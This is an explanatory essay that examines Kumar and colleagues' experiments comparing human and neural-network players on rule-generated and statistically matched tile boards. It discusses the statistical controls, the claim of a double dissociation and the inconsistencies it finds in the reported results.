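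## What do the matched boards share, and what do they not?

Kumar and colleagues compared their finished boards with the rule-generated ones on three statistics, and the averages mostly agreed. But boards can agree on all three and still differ in ways a player could exploit. Without some difference of that kind, there would be no effect for the experiment to detect.

### Three statistics

The first-order statistic is the number of red tiles on a board minus the number of blue ones. The second-order statistic is the number of same-coloured pairs minus the number of mixed pairs, counting every pair of tiles that share an edge. The third-order statistic is the number of single-coloured chains minus the number of mixed ones, counting every chain of three tiles (a tile, its neighbour and the neighbour's neighbour). In their first study, Kumar and colleagues called these Ising statistics, after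 a physics model of magnets as grids of sites that point up or down.

All three are easy to count on a 3 by 3 board, with R for red and B for blue:

```
R R B
R R B
B B B
```

There are four red tiles and five blue ones, so the first-order statistic is −1. Of the 12 neighbouring pairs, eight match and four do not, which gives 4. Of the 22 chains of three, including those that turn a corner, seven have a single colour and 15 are mixed, which gives −8.

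A 7 by 7 board has 84 pairs and 214 chains. In the two boards below, a dot is a blue tile.

```
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. R R R R . .        . . R R R . .
. R R R R . .        . . R R R . .
. . . . . . .        . . R R . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

Both boards score −33, 60 and 82 on the three statistics, but only the left one is a rectangle. A player who expects rectangles is likely to uncover a blue tile at the missing corner of the right board.

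Comparing averages can hide further differences. The pyramid rule in the 2023 study makes pyramids of 4, 9 or 16 red tiles. If the three sizes are equally common, the average is about 9.7 red tiles. A set of boards with nine or ten red tiles each could match that average without containing any 16-tile pyramids.

In the first study, none of the three statistics differed significantly between the two sets (p > 0.05 for each). In the eight-rule study, Kumar and colleagues found exceptions in the second- and third-order statistics of the pyramid and symmetry boards. With eight rules and three statistics there were 24 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if all the sets matched, and a few exceptions are not very alarming. It's less clear what the non-significant comparisons establish, and Kumar and colleagues call the check only a "sanity check".

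### What a non-significant difference leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this can happen because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. If an experimenter compares 24 boards from each set and the true averages differ by half a standard deviation, an ordinary t-test will miss the difference about 60 per cent of the time.

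Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of a match. In *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) surveyed articles from 2011 to 2013 in a journal on the neuroscience of language. In 58 of the articles, researchers ran significance tests on known properties of their stimuli or participants, and in 47 of those, they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups matched.

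Sassenhagen and Alday also object that such tests are about the population the stimuli came from, when the experimenter needs to know about the stimuli themselves. The objection applies only partly to the tile game. Agents trained on fresh boards from each process, so the population matters for them. But each person played 24 particular boards, and the experimenter can count the tiles on those and report the difference.

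For the population, an equivalence test asks a more useful question. The experimenter first chooses a difference Δ that would be small enough to ignore. The test then considers two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction and that it is at least Δ in the other. Only if the data reject both can the experimenter call the sets equivalent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the two test values, here for bounds of equal size:

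t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ) / SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ) / SE

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two sets, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them.

Suppose 24 boards from each set have average first-order statistics of −29 and −31, each with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenter decides to ignore differences of up to two red tiles. Recolouring one tile changes the statistic by 2, so Δ is 4. The standard error is 2.31, and an ordinary t-test gives t = 0.87, which is not significant. But t_U is −0.87, and it would have to be below about −1.68 to rule out a difference of 4. So the experimenter can conclude neither that the sets differ nor that they are equivalent.

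With 400 boards from each set and the same averages, t_U is −3.5 and the sets count as equivalent. The ordinary test is now significant too, because the larger sample is enough to detect a real difference that is too small to matter.

Lakens calculates that if two groups truly do not differ, an experimenter needs 191 observations per group for an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within 0.3 standard deviations, and 1,713 for equivalence within 0.1. Recruiting that many people is expensive, but a computer can easily generate thousands of boards.

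Choosing Δ is harder. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If the pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to produce that effect, an experimenter who shows that it changed by less than 0.1 can argue that acidity isn't a sufficient explanation. For the tile game, an experimenter would need to find out how large a mismatch in each statistic would explain people's advantage on rule-generated boards, and set Δ well below that.

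Sassenhagen and Alday recommend including such statistics in the analysis, to estimate the effect of interest with them held constant. The neighbour-relative score already makes some of this adjustment, because the simple strategy plays the same boards as the person or agent. But neither method can adjust for an unmeasured regularity that affects play.

### A rule that pairs and triples miss

As an example, a rule might require an even number of red tiles in a two-by-two block. Eight of the 16 possible arrangements satisfy it: one with no red tiles, six with two and one with four. The example assumes that all eight are equally common.

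Any single tile is then red half the time. Any two tiles show each of their four combinations a quarter of the time, and any three show each of their eight combinations an eighth of the time, because for each combination of three, exactly one colour for the fourth tile makes the number of red tiles even. So someone who examines up to three tiles at a time can't distinguish these blocks from fair coin tosses. But a player who knows the rule and has seen three tiles can always name the fourth tile's colour, and would be right only half the time with coin tosses.

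In Julesz's even texture, every two-by-two block of a grid contains an even number of black tiles. On a 7 by 7 board, the 13 tiles in the top row and left column therefore determine the other 36. Yet all three of Kumar and colleagues' statistics are, on average, the same as for pure noise.

The third-order statistic is also weaker than its name suggests. Write a, b and c for the three tiles of a chain, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. The chain adds 1 to the statistic if all three tiles match and subtracts 1 otherwise, which is the same as

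(ab + bc + ac − 1) / 2

Each product depends on only two tiles, so the statistic adds information about pairs two steps apart but cannot detect a regularity that involves three tiles at once. If every chain of three tiles had to have an even number of red ones, the four legal arrangements would be BBB, RRB, RBR and BRR. One of these four has a single colour, the same proportion as the two in eight that coin tosses produce.

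Vision researchers use a fuller set of measures than the tile studies do. *Systematic Differences Between Perceptually Relevant Image Statistics* lists ten for a two-by-two block of pixels: one for single pixels, four for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole block. Each pair statistic is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, as in the tile studies, but vertical, horizontal and diagonal pairs have separate values. Kumar and colleagues pool the vertical and horizontal pairs, so a board of horizontal stripes scores the same when turned on its side. *Natural scene statistics relate to perceptual salience* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2013) reports that people are sensitive to fourth-order correlations in artificial textures, so the tile studies' check leaves out regularities that people can see.

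The metamer boards may also resemble the rule-generated boards in ways the three statistics don't measure. The masked-prediction network predicted each hidden tile from the other 48, so it could have learned regularities that involve many tiles and reproduced them in the metamers.

### Why a perfect match would leave nothing to find

The experimenter has to leave some statistics unmatched, because if every statistic matched, the two sets would have the same distribution and no learner could tell them apart.

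Let P(b) be the probability of board b under the rule and Q(b) its probability among the metamers. Let N(b) be the number of blue tiles that a certain player uncovers on that board, on average. The difference between the player's averages on the two sets is

Σ [P(b) − Q(b)] × N(b)

where the sum runs over all possible boards. If P and Q are equal for every board, the sum is zero whatever method the player uses. Training would not help either, since agents trained on the two sets would have had the same experience apart from chance.

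A computer could store a list of all 784 filled rectangles and pick each one as often as the rectangle rule would produce it. This would give the same boards in the same proportions as the rule, so nobody could play them any differently. The boards would therefore not qualify as metamers, even though the computer never applies the rule.

Kumar and colleagues wrote in their first study that the main difference between the two sets was how they had been generated. But players see only the boards, so the process can matter only through the boards it produces. In that study, for example, people played the metamer boards that happened to fit the rules better than the other metamer boards, although the same process had produced both.

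If people do better on rule-generated boards, the cause must be a statistic that the experimenter did not match. One such statistic is whether a board obeys the rule. If each board scores 1 for obeying and 0 for not obeying, the average is 1 for the rule-generated boards and lower for the metamers. But other unmatched statistics could also produce the advantage. For example, the red tiles of a rectangle always form one connected patch, while a metamer board may have a stray red tile in a corner. A person who had noticed only that red tiles stick together could do better on the rectangles without thinking of a rectangle.

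The central difficulty with the method is that a rule and a full set of statistics can be two descriptions of the same distribution. Anyone who claims that people use rules and agents use statistics has to explain what makes some descriptions abstract and others not.

### Is a rule a shorter description?

Kumar and colleagues base their hypothesis on the assumption that a rule is "simpler and lower-dimensional" than a description of the statistics it produces. On this view, the rectangle rule and the list of 784 boards describe the same distribution, but the rule is abstract because it is much shorter. The rule is also easier to extend, since it works on a 10 by 10 grid and the list does not.

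Description length is normally measured in bits (yes-or-no answers). The total is the bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed to identify each board given the rule. Without a rule, a board takes 49 bits, one per tile. With the rectangle rule, it takes log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits if all 784 rectangles are equally likely. With the copy rule, it takes about 16 bits, 9 for the colours of the block and about 7 to pick one of the 132 ways to place two blocks without overlap.

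The rules can be written in a sentence or a few lines of code, while the masked-prediction network has 7,350 adjustable numbers. This difference seems to support Kumar and colleagues, but the network is only one description of the metamer boards, and there could be a much shorter one. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity, and no general procedure can compute it. An experimenter can find a short description but usually can't prove it is the shortest.

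The length of a rule also depends on the language used to describe it. The rectangle rule is one word long if "rectangle" is a basic term, and much longer if the language can refer only to individual tiles. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people's prior knowledge of concepts such as the rectangle could explain some of their advantage. If an experimenter chose a language in which people's favourite patterns have short descriptions, that choice would guarantee the finding that people prefer short descriptions. The experimenter therefore has to choose the language on other grounds, before anyone plays.

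Even then, length may not predict what people find easy. Symmetry is short to state in most languages, yet Kumar and colleagues found no clear human advantage on symmetry boards over their metamers. The even-number rule is about as short as any, but I expect few people would discover it by uncovering tiles.

The comparison also has to control for how much the boards vary. A copy with one wrong tile takes extra bits to describe, because the description must include the position of the wrong tile. If the metamer boards vary more than the rule-generated ones, they will be harder to predict even for a player who knows exactly how they were made, and people could do worse on them for that reason alone. This can't easily explain why some agents do better on metamers, since unpredictable boards should make the game harder for them too. But Kumar and colleagues concede that the network that made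 the metamers may have given them statistics that suit other networks.

An experimenter could control both quantities, at least roughly, by choosing 784 arbitrary boards whose average statistics match those of the rectangles and using each equally often. Picking out one of these boards would still take 9.6 bits. A full list of them would take 784 × 49 = 38,416 bits, and probably no description would be nearly as short as the rectangle rule. But an arbitrary list gives learners little they can apply to boards they haven't seen.

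A better design would use many rules, all written in one fixed programming language, that differ in length but produce boards with similar low-order statistics and similar variety. If people's scores got worse as the rules got longer and the agents' scores did not, that would be much more direct evidence that people prefer short descriptions. The 2023 study did not vary length in this way.

### Maximum-entropy controls

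Another way to make matched boards is to choose the statistics first and leave everything else as random as possible. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P(b) log P(b), measures how random it is. A maximum-entropy model has the highest entropy of all the distributions that reproduce the chosen statistics. Neuroscientists use such models to study groups of cells in which each cell is either firing or silent, much as each tile is either red or blue.

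As *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) notes, the mathematical form of the solution is known for any choice of statistics. If s₁ and s₂ are a board's first- and second-order statistics, it is

P(b) = (1/Z) × exp[h s₁(b) + J s₂(b)]

The experimenter adjusts h and J until the averages match those of the rule-generated boards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If J is zero, the tiles are independent tosses of a biased coin. If J is positive, neighbouring tiles tend to be the same colour. With h = 0 and J = 0.5, a tile with three red neighbours and one blue one is red with probability 0.88.

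With this method the experimenter knows which statistics the model is built to match. The conditional distributions all come from a single formula, so they cannot contradict one another as a masked-prediction network's can. *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* used maximum-entropy textures to test one regularity at a time. The experimenters controlled how often groups of one, two, three or four pixels contained an even number of white pixels, kept the textures otherwise as random as possible, and trained rats to tell them from noise.

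Shuffling is a simpler control. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018) points out that shuffling is sometimes equivalent to a maximum-entropy model. For the tile game, an experimenter could build each new board by taking each tile's colour from the same position on a different, randomly chosen rule-generated board. This would preserve how often each position is red and remove any relationship between tiles.

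But many distributions reproduce the same statistics, and *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity* (2016) calls the choice of the most random one "arguably debatable". The study compared maximum-entropy models with randomly chosen models that met the same constraints. In some cases maximum entropy did no better, which the study linked to strong correlations among the neurons. Rules such as the rectangle create very strong correlations between tiles, so a maximum-entropy model that matches only the first two statistics would probably produce boards that look little like rectangles. Such boards are acceptable as a control, but people's advantage on the real rectangles would then be unsurprising.

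The experimenter also has to check that the finished boards match. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) criticises a study of brain activity for relying on maximum-entropy data without directly showing that those data matched its recordings from the visual cortex.

A series of these controls could be more informative than a single set of metamers. The first set would match the rule-generated boards only in the statistics of single tiles, the next would also match pairs, and later sets would match larger and larger groups. The experimenter could then see how much must match before people or agents perform equally well on the control and rule-generated boards. If agents did so once pairs matched, but people only once much larger groups matched, people would be benefiting from regularities that involve many tiles, though these might still not be the rule.

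## What did the first experiment, with chains, trees and loops, find?

In the first experiment with metamer boards, people did better on the rule-generated boards than on the metamers, while a trained agent did better on the metamers. But people outscored that agent on both sets. An agent beat people on the metamers only after the experimenters changed its first layer, and the claim of a double dissociation depends largely on that change.

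Kumar presented the experiment in *Meta-Learning of Compositional Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, at a 2020 workshop, and Kumar and colleagues published the full study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The explanation changed slightly. The workshop abstract describes networks as biased toward "simpler statistical patterns", while the published paper treats the rules as simple and the statistics as their consequence.

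### Growing a board from one tile

The rule-generated boards come from a grammar, a set of instructions for building a pattern in steps. The grammar produces chains, trees and loops in equal proportions. Kumar and colleagues chose these three forms because people use them to organise many kinds of knowledge. Political opinions run along a line from left to right, species branch into an evolutionary tree, and the seasons repeat in a cycle. The idea of a grammar for such forms comes from a 2008 model of human learning by Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum.

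Every board begins with one red tile, the start tile, and each step of the grammar, called a production, colours more tiles red. A chain keeps growing in one direction. A tree gains two red tiles at right angles to each other, then two more next to one of those, but never forms a two-by-two red square. A loop's first production makes the start tile the corner of a two-by-two red square, and the next adds a second square that shares one edge with the first.

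Each of these examples shows part of a board. S is the start tile, R is any other red tile and a dot is a blue tile.

```
chain            tree             loop
. . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . . . . .      . R . . . .      . . . . . .
. S R R R .      . S R R . .      . . S R . .
. . . . . .      . . R . . .      . . R R . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The tree has gone through two productions. In the second, the tile to the right of S gained one neighbour on its right and one below. It could not have gained one above, because that would have completed a red square.

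After each production, growth stops with probability 0.5. If every board gets at least one production and the edges of the grid don't interfere, the chance of exactly k productions is

P(k) = (1/2)ᵏ

Half of the boards then stop after one production and a quarter after two, and half of the trees have only three red tiles. Patterns this small give a player little chance to use a rule. A red tile next to the start tile could belong to a chain, a tree or a loop, so even a player who knew the whole grammar would have to guess at first.

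The red tile that players see at the beginning of a rule-generated board is always the start tile, from which the rest of the pattern grew. Metamer boards have no start tile, so their first visible tile can't give players the same information. Some of people's advantage on rule-generated boards could come from noticing that the pattern grows from the first tile they see.

### The players

Kumar and colleagues recruited 50 people online, paid them $1.50 each and assigned 25 to each set of boards. Everyone played the same 24 test boards as the agents, in random order. Each agent had practised on a million boards, whereas people had no practice.

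The first agent passes the board through two fully connected layers of 49 units. Their output, the previous click and its reward then go to 120 LSTM units. By a rough count, the agent has a little over 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

It learned by advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method in which the network outputs two things: a probability for each possible click, and an estimate V of the points still to come. Training compares V with the points that actually follow:

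A = (r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + …) − V

Here r₀ is the reward for the click itself, r₁ the reward for the next click, and so on. A positive A means the click turned out better than the estimate, and training makes that click more likely in similar positions, or less likely if A is negative. The factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the ten-point bonus for the last red tile counts for about 5.9 points if it comes five clicks later. The agent gets information about chains, trees and loops only from the boards.

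Because separate agents trained on the two sets, unfamiliarity can't explain a difference between their scores.

### The first scores

People uncovered significantly fewer blue tiles on the rule-generated boards (p < 0.0001). They improved on both sets over the 24 boards, but more on the rule-generated ones (p = 0.0006). So some of their advantage probably came from learning during the experiment rather than from ordinary life.

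The agent did better on the metamer boards, but people beat it on both sets (p < 0.0001 for each). Its neighbour-relative score was worse than zero, meaning that even after a million games it did worse than the simple strategy. This makes it a poor example of a successful statistical learner.

Kumar and colleagues considered two reasons why people did so well even on metamers. Some metamer boards happen to fit the grammar, and people may also expect nearby tiles to belong together. To test the second explanation, they gave a new agent that expectation.

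### Adding a bias toward nearby tiles

In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every tile, and nothing distinguishes a neighbouring tile from a distant one, so scrambling the tiles in the same way on every board would not make the task harder for the agent to learn. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the board, so whatever the network learns about a patch in one corner applies everywhere. With one number per tile, a fully connected layer of 49 units has 2,401 weights, while a single 3 by 3 filter has nine.

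Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's first fully connected layer with a convolutional one. The new agent beat the simple strategy. It also beat people on the metamer boards (p < 0.0001), but people still beat it on the rule-generated boards (p < 0.0001). The convolutional layer can express less than the one it replaced, so the improvement came from a more suitable bias, not greater expressive power.

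Some invented figures for the average number of blue tiles show why this matters for the claim of a double dissociation:

| | Rule-generated boards | Metamer boards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 8 |
| First agent | 12 | 10 |
| Convolutional agent | 9 | 7 |

The third row shows that people did better than the convolutional agent on one set of boards and worse on the other, so no single ranking by skill fits both results. The first two rows alone could be explained by people being better players and skill making more difference on the rule-generated boards.

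Neuropsychologists use the term for a similar pattern in patients. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs comprehension. Opposite difficulties in two patients suggest that the two abilities are at least partly independent, whereas a single patient who does badly on one test might just have a more serious injury.

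The first agent's results already ruled out the explanation that the two sets differ only in difficulty, because people and the agent would then both have done better on the easier set. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves more generally that if two measures move in opposite directions between two conditions, they cannot both depend on the same single cue, provided that each measure always rises with the cue. The convolutional agent was needed to rule out the other simple explanation, a general difference in skill. Neither result identifies what people and agents do differently, so explaining the crossed result in terms of "rules" and "statistics" needs a separate argument.

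The new agent also weakens the objection that boards made by one network may suit similar networks. The first agent starts with two layers of the same kind as those in the network that made the metamers, but the new agent has a different first layer and still did well. It is also a neural network, though, and may share other peculiarities with the network that made the metamers.

It is less clear how well the results represent these types of agent in general. Kumar and colleagues trained four agents, one for each combination of network and set of boards, and their appendix compares participants with "agent runs". If those runs are repeated games by the same trained network, the p-values don't show how much the scores would change if the network were retrained from a new seed. The seed can matter a great deal, since some of the transformers trained by Qin and colleagues learned opposite rules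 from the same data. Later work makes a fluke less likely. Kumar and colleagues found a crossed result again in 2022 with a different training algorithm, and they used a convolutional layer in the main agent of their eight-rule study.

The 2021 paper's practical conclusion is that training on rule-generated tasks may not be enough to make a network learn the rule, and that architecture still matters. The experiment supports the claim about architecture only for spatial knowledge, because none of the agents had an architecture designed to favour rules. Researchers still disagree about what training alone can achieve. Lake and Baroni's transformer later applied new grammars about as reliably as people did, but Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, argue that such training has systematic limits.

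### Evidence from individual moves

A player who works out a board's rule while playing should make fewer mistakes later on. Kumar and colleagues therefore split the play on each board into halves and compared their success rates (the share of clicks that uncover a red tile). On rule-generated boards, people's success rate rose in the second half (p < 0.0001) and the agent's fell. On metamer boards, the agent's rate rose (p = 0.0014) and people's did not.

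This comparison can separate players who have the same score. Suppose two players each uncover eight red tiles and four blue ones, in these orders:

```
B R B B R B | R R R R R R
R R R R R R | B B R B B R
```

The first player's success rate rises from two in six to six in six, as if they had recognised the pattern halfway through. The second player's rate falls by the same amount, but they may have started with good expectations and then had trouble finding the last few tiles. An agent that has played a million games could have such expectations before its first click, so a falling success rate is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule.

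The agent's improvement on metamer boards also complicates a simple contrast between rules and statistics. If people's rising success shows that they are working out a board's structure, the same reasoning suggests that the agent was working out something about each metamer board as it played.

A comparison within the metamer set gives better evidence that people were using the grammar. Kumar and colleagues listed every board the grammar can produce on a 7 by 7 grid and checked which metamer test boards were on the list. The same people played both kinds of metamer board, and they did better on the listed ones (p < 0.0001). The agents showed no significant difference (p > 0.05).

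Stray red tiles are another possible explanation, as they were for the rectangles. The grammar always adds tiles next to existing red ones, while some of the remaining metamers may have red tiles far from the others. The comparison used the number of blue tiles rather than neighbour-relative scores, which would have corrected for at least part of this difference. The fully connected agent had no built-in preference for nearby tiles, so it might not have benefited from connected boards even if people did.

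The paper also follows play on one chain board move by move, showing what proportion of people and of agents chose each tile next. By the fifth step, people had recognised the chain and from then on clicked only along its line, while the agents kept trying blue tiles off the line. A single example can't show how common this was, and a player who knew only that red tiles tend to touch would make the same kind of mistake.

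## What did the larger experiment, with eight rules and 800 people, find?

In the 2023 study, people again did better on rule-generated boards than on metamers, while the agents, taken together, again did better on metamers. But the agents' results varied widely from rule to rule, and both differences appeared together for only three of the eight rules.

The earlier experiment mixed chains, trees and loops in one set of boards, so its result could have depended on that mixture. This time Kumar and colleagues gave each rule its own boards, metamers, agents and groups of people.

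### The eight rules

Four of the rules are based on *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described patterns that are hard for a very simple neural network to learn.

- Copy: a 3 by 3 block of randomly coloured tiles appears twice, without overlap.
- Symmetry: the red tiles mirror each other across a row or column. The generator colours one tile on the axis red, then four times adds a red tile next to an existing one on one side, together with its mirror image.
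- Rectangle: the red tiles fill a rectangle.
- Connected: the red tiles form a closed loop around a small blue patch.

The other four are more general shapes.

- Tree: the branching pattern from the first experiment, now without the chains and loops.
- Pyramid: a base of three, five or seven red tiles, with each row two tiles shorter than the one below. The whole pyramid may lie on its side or upside down.
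- Cross: two lines of red tiles, either upright or diagonal, that meet at one tile and have arms of random length.
- Zigzag: a staircase with steps of equal size that runs to the edge of the board.

Here is one possible board for each of the six rules that have not yet had a picture. A dot is a blue tile.

```
copy               symmetry           connected
R . R . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
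. R R . . . .      . . . . . . .      . R R R R . .
R . . . . . .      . R R . R R .      . R . . R . .
. . . . R . R      . . R R R . .      . R R . R . .
. . . . . R R      . . R . R . .      . . R R R . .
. . . . R . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
```

pyramid            cross              zigzag
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      R R R . . . .
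. . . . . . .      . R . . . . .      . . R . . . .
. . . . . . .      . . R . R . .      . . R R R . .
. . . R . . .      . . . R . . .      . . . . R . .
. . R R R . .      . . R . R . .      . . . . R R R
. R R R R R .      . . . . . R .      . . . . . . R
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .      . . . . . . R
```

Kumar and colleagues call the rules abstract because each one holds for every board in its set, is easy to describe, and uses a concept that also makes sense away from the grid.

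Knowing the rule helps players in different ways on different boards. On a zigzag board, a player who has worked out the step size can predict everything that follows. On a copy board, the first block is random, and knowing the rule doesn't help until the player has found part of that block and has an idea of where the second one is.

The rules also differ in how many boards they can produce. Fewer than 200 different pyramids fit on the grid, compared with 784 rectangles and tens of thousands of copy boards. An agent that plays two million games on pyramids therefore sees each one more than 10,000 times on average. Kumar and colleagues kept the test boards out of the training set, but a test pyramid may just be a training pyramid shifted one column to the left.

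The neighbour-relative score is poorly suited to copy boards and diagonal crosses. The two blocks of a copy board often don't touch, and the red tiles of a diagonal cross meet only at their corners. A strategy that clicks only beside known red tiles can therefore run out of places to click before it has found all the red ones, and the article doesn't specify what it does then. This matters more when comparing different sets of boards than when comparing people with agents on the same boards, where both are measured against the same baseline.

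### The players

Kumar and colleagues recruited 800 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played 24 boards from one of 16 sets (one set of rule boards and one of metamers for each of the eight rules), with 50 people per set. They earned $2.25, or about $13.55 an hour, so a session took roughly ten minutes and each board about 25 seconds. Everyone read in the instructions that they would click on tiles to reveal two-dimensional patterns, so people who played the metamers also had a reason to look for a pattern. The team had registered the plan for the human experiments in advance.

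The main agent had nearly the same design as the convolutional agent in the first experiment. A separate agent trained on each of the 16 sets for two million games, twice as many as before.

Before that training, Kumar and colleagues searched for good settings, such as the learning rate and the reward for trying unfamiliar clicks. For each set, they tried up to 600 combinations within 80 hours. Each trial lasted up to 500,000 games and stopped early if its reward fell below the median of earlier trials. They then used the combination with the highest training reward for the full two million games. Because each set had its own search, an agent's poor score on one set is unlikely to come from settings chosen for another.

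All the agents in the study were small networks trained from scratch, with no experience of pictures, language or other games. The people had seen rectangles and staircases all their lives. The experiment therefore compares people's existing biases with whatever a small network acquires from one family of boards.

### The pooled scores

Kumar and colleagues first combined the scores for all eight rules. In the table, t is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. It is negative when the first-named player or set has the better score (fewer blue tiles relative to the simple strategy). Since t grows with the number of scores, the last column gives the difference in standard deviations, which is the absolute value of t multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores in the two groups.

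| Comparison | Better result | t | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: rule-generated boards against metamers | Rule-generated boards | −13.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents: metamers against rule-generated boards | Metamers | −4.9 | 0.63 |
| Rule-generated boards: people against agents | People | −13.2 | 1.37 |
| Metamers: agents against people | No significant difference (p = 0.341) | −1.0 | 0.10 |

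The p-values for the other three comparisons are all below 0.001. An analysis of variance, which tests several factors at once, also showed that the gap between the two kinds of board differed between people and agents (F = 889, p < 0.001).

The last row of the table is a problem for the claim of a double dissociation. Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that neural networks did significantly better than people on the metamers, but the pooled scores do not show this. Agents did significantly better on the metamers of seven rules, but people did so much better on those of the eighth, cross (t = 27.6), that this cancelled most of the agents' lead. One extreme result can have this effect because every rule contributes the same number of scores to the pooled average.

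### The results for each rule

The table below gives the direction of each significant difference for the main agent. It combines the article's text with the rule-by-rule tests in the supplement to the March 2023 preprint by Kumar and colleagues.

| Rule | People did better on | Agent did better on | Ahead on rule-generated boards | Ahead on metamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Rule-generated | Metamers | People | Agent |
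| Symmetry | No clear difference | Metamers | No clear difference | Agent |
| Rectangle | Rule-generated | Rule-generated | People | Agent |
| Connected | Rule-generated | Metamers | People | Agent |
| Tree | Rule-generated | No clear difference | Agent | Agent |
| Pyramid | Rule-generated | Metamers | People | Agent |
| Cross | Rule-generated | Rule-generated | No clear difference | People |
| Zigzag | Rule-generated | No clear difference | People | Agent |

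Only three of the eight rules, copy, connected and pyramid, show the full pattern. For these rules, people do better on the rule-generated boards than on the metamers, and the agent does the reverse. People also outperform the agent on the rule-generated boards, while the agent outperforms people on the metamers. Pyramid is one of the two rules whose metamers failed the check on second- and third-order statistics, so only copy and connected show the full pattern with matching measured statistics.

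The pattern was weaker for rectangles and zigzags. People beat the agent on the rule-generated boards and lost to it on the metamers, but the agent did no better on the metamers than on the rule-generated boards, and with rectangles it did worse. Of the seven rules where the agent beat people on the metamers, its lead was least certain for rectangles (p = 0.016).

Trees are the clearest case against a simple contrast between people and networks, because the agent beat people on both the trees (t = 9.1) and their metamers (t = −15.9). It also did about equally well on both sets, perhaps because many of the trees were again too small for the rule to help much. People still did better on trees than on tree metamers, so something about the trees helped them.

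The agent did about as well as people on crosses but far worse on the cross metamers. Those metamers may be unusually hard to learn, or that agent's training may have gone badly. Training more agents on the same boards could show which.

People did better on rule-generated boards much more consistently than the agent did better on metamers. Counting only significant differences, people did better on the rule-generated boards for seven rules and on the metamers for none. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time. The agent did better on metamers for four rules and on rule-generated boards for two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 69 per cent of the time. The agent's pooled result therefore describes these eight rules but is weak evidence of how it would do on other rules.

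### Disagreements between the text and the tables

Kumar and colleagues state in the text of both the preprint and the article that people beat the agent on seven of the eight rule-generated sets, all except cross. The preprint's table shows a significant lead for people on only five. Their lead was not significant for symmetry (p = 0.246) or cross (p = 0.144), and the agent was ahead on trees.

A second inconsistency also involves trees. Kumar and colleagues first report that, for all eight rules, people and the main agent differed significantly in how they responded to the two kinds of board. They later say this was true for seven rules, with tree as the exception. They may have changed the figures for trees between versions of the analysis without updating every sentence.

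Some smaller slips make the study harder to reconstruct. Each person played 24 boards according to the description of the methods, but 25 according to the description of the follow-up. In the preprint's list of settings for the additional networks, both entries for each rule are labeled as metamers, so a reader can't tell which settings belong to which set.

None of this affects the pooled t-values, but it reduces the number of rules on which people and the agent each beat the other from an apparent seven to five. Kumar and colleagues have made their data and code public, so anyone can settle the figures for trees by recalculating them.

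In the article's introduction, Kumar and colleagues call the results "preliminary evidence" about what people and networks are predisposed to learn. In the summary for general readers, they write that the findings "confirm" that people typically use abstraction and networks typically use pattern matching. The table of results for each rule fits the more cautious wording better.

### Fifteen scores, but perhaps one network

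The degrees of freedom in the tests imply that each set of boards has 15 agent scores. These could come from 15 separately trained networks or from one network that played the test boards 15 times. The methods description suggests it was one network, since it refers to a single selected model that trained for two million games and was then tested.

The size of some t-values points the same way. For one of the additional networks, a transformer, the comparison between rectangles and their metamers gives t = −183. With 15 scores on each side, the two averages are

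183 × √(2/15) ≈ 67

standard deviations apart. Networks trained separately by reinforcement learning usually vary much more than this from one run to the next. Repeated games by one network would vary little, because the only source of variation is the chance involved in choosing each click.

If there was only one network per set, then, as in the first experiment, the tiny p-values don't show whether retrained networks would differ in the same way. The human results don't have this weakness, because each condition has 50 different people. For the agents, the best check against a fluke is whether the result recurs with other rules and other kinds of network.

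### Three other architectures

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other designs that researchers had linked to learning abstractions. These can take longer to train, so the team trained each one on eight million games per set.

An Episodic Planning Network adds a memory of recent moves to the LSTM agent. Each move is stored as the board before the click, the click, and the board afterwards. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each stored move and passes the result to the LSTM. Memory sizes selected in the search for settings ranged from 5 to 40 moves.

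The transformer treats the 49 tiles as a sequence. It represents each tile with a code for its state (covered, red or blue) plus a learned code for its position. Attention layers then combine information from any tiles on the board, however far apart, which should help with a rule such as copy. These transformers had two to nine layers and used 16 to 64 numbers to represent each tile. The smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers for each piece of text.

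A Compositional Relational Network, or CoRelNet, compares every tile with every other and passes the resulting 49 by 49 table of similarities through two fully connected layers. Its designers wanted a network biased toward detecting which things are the same.

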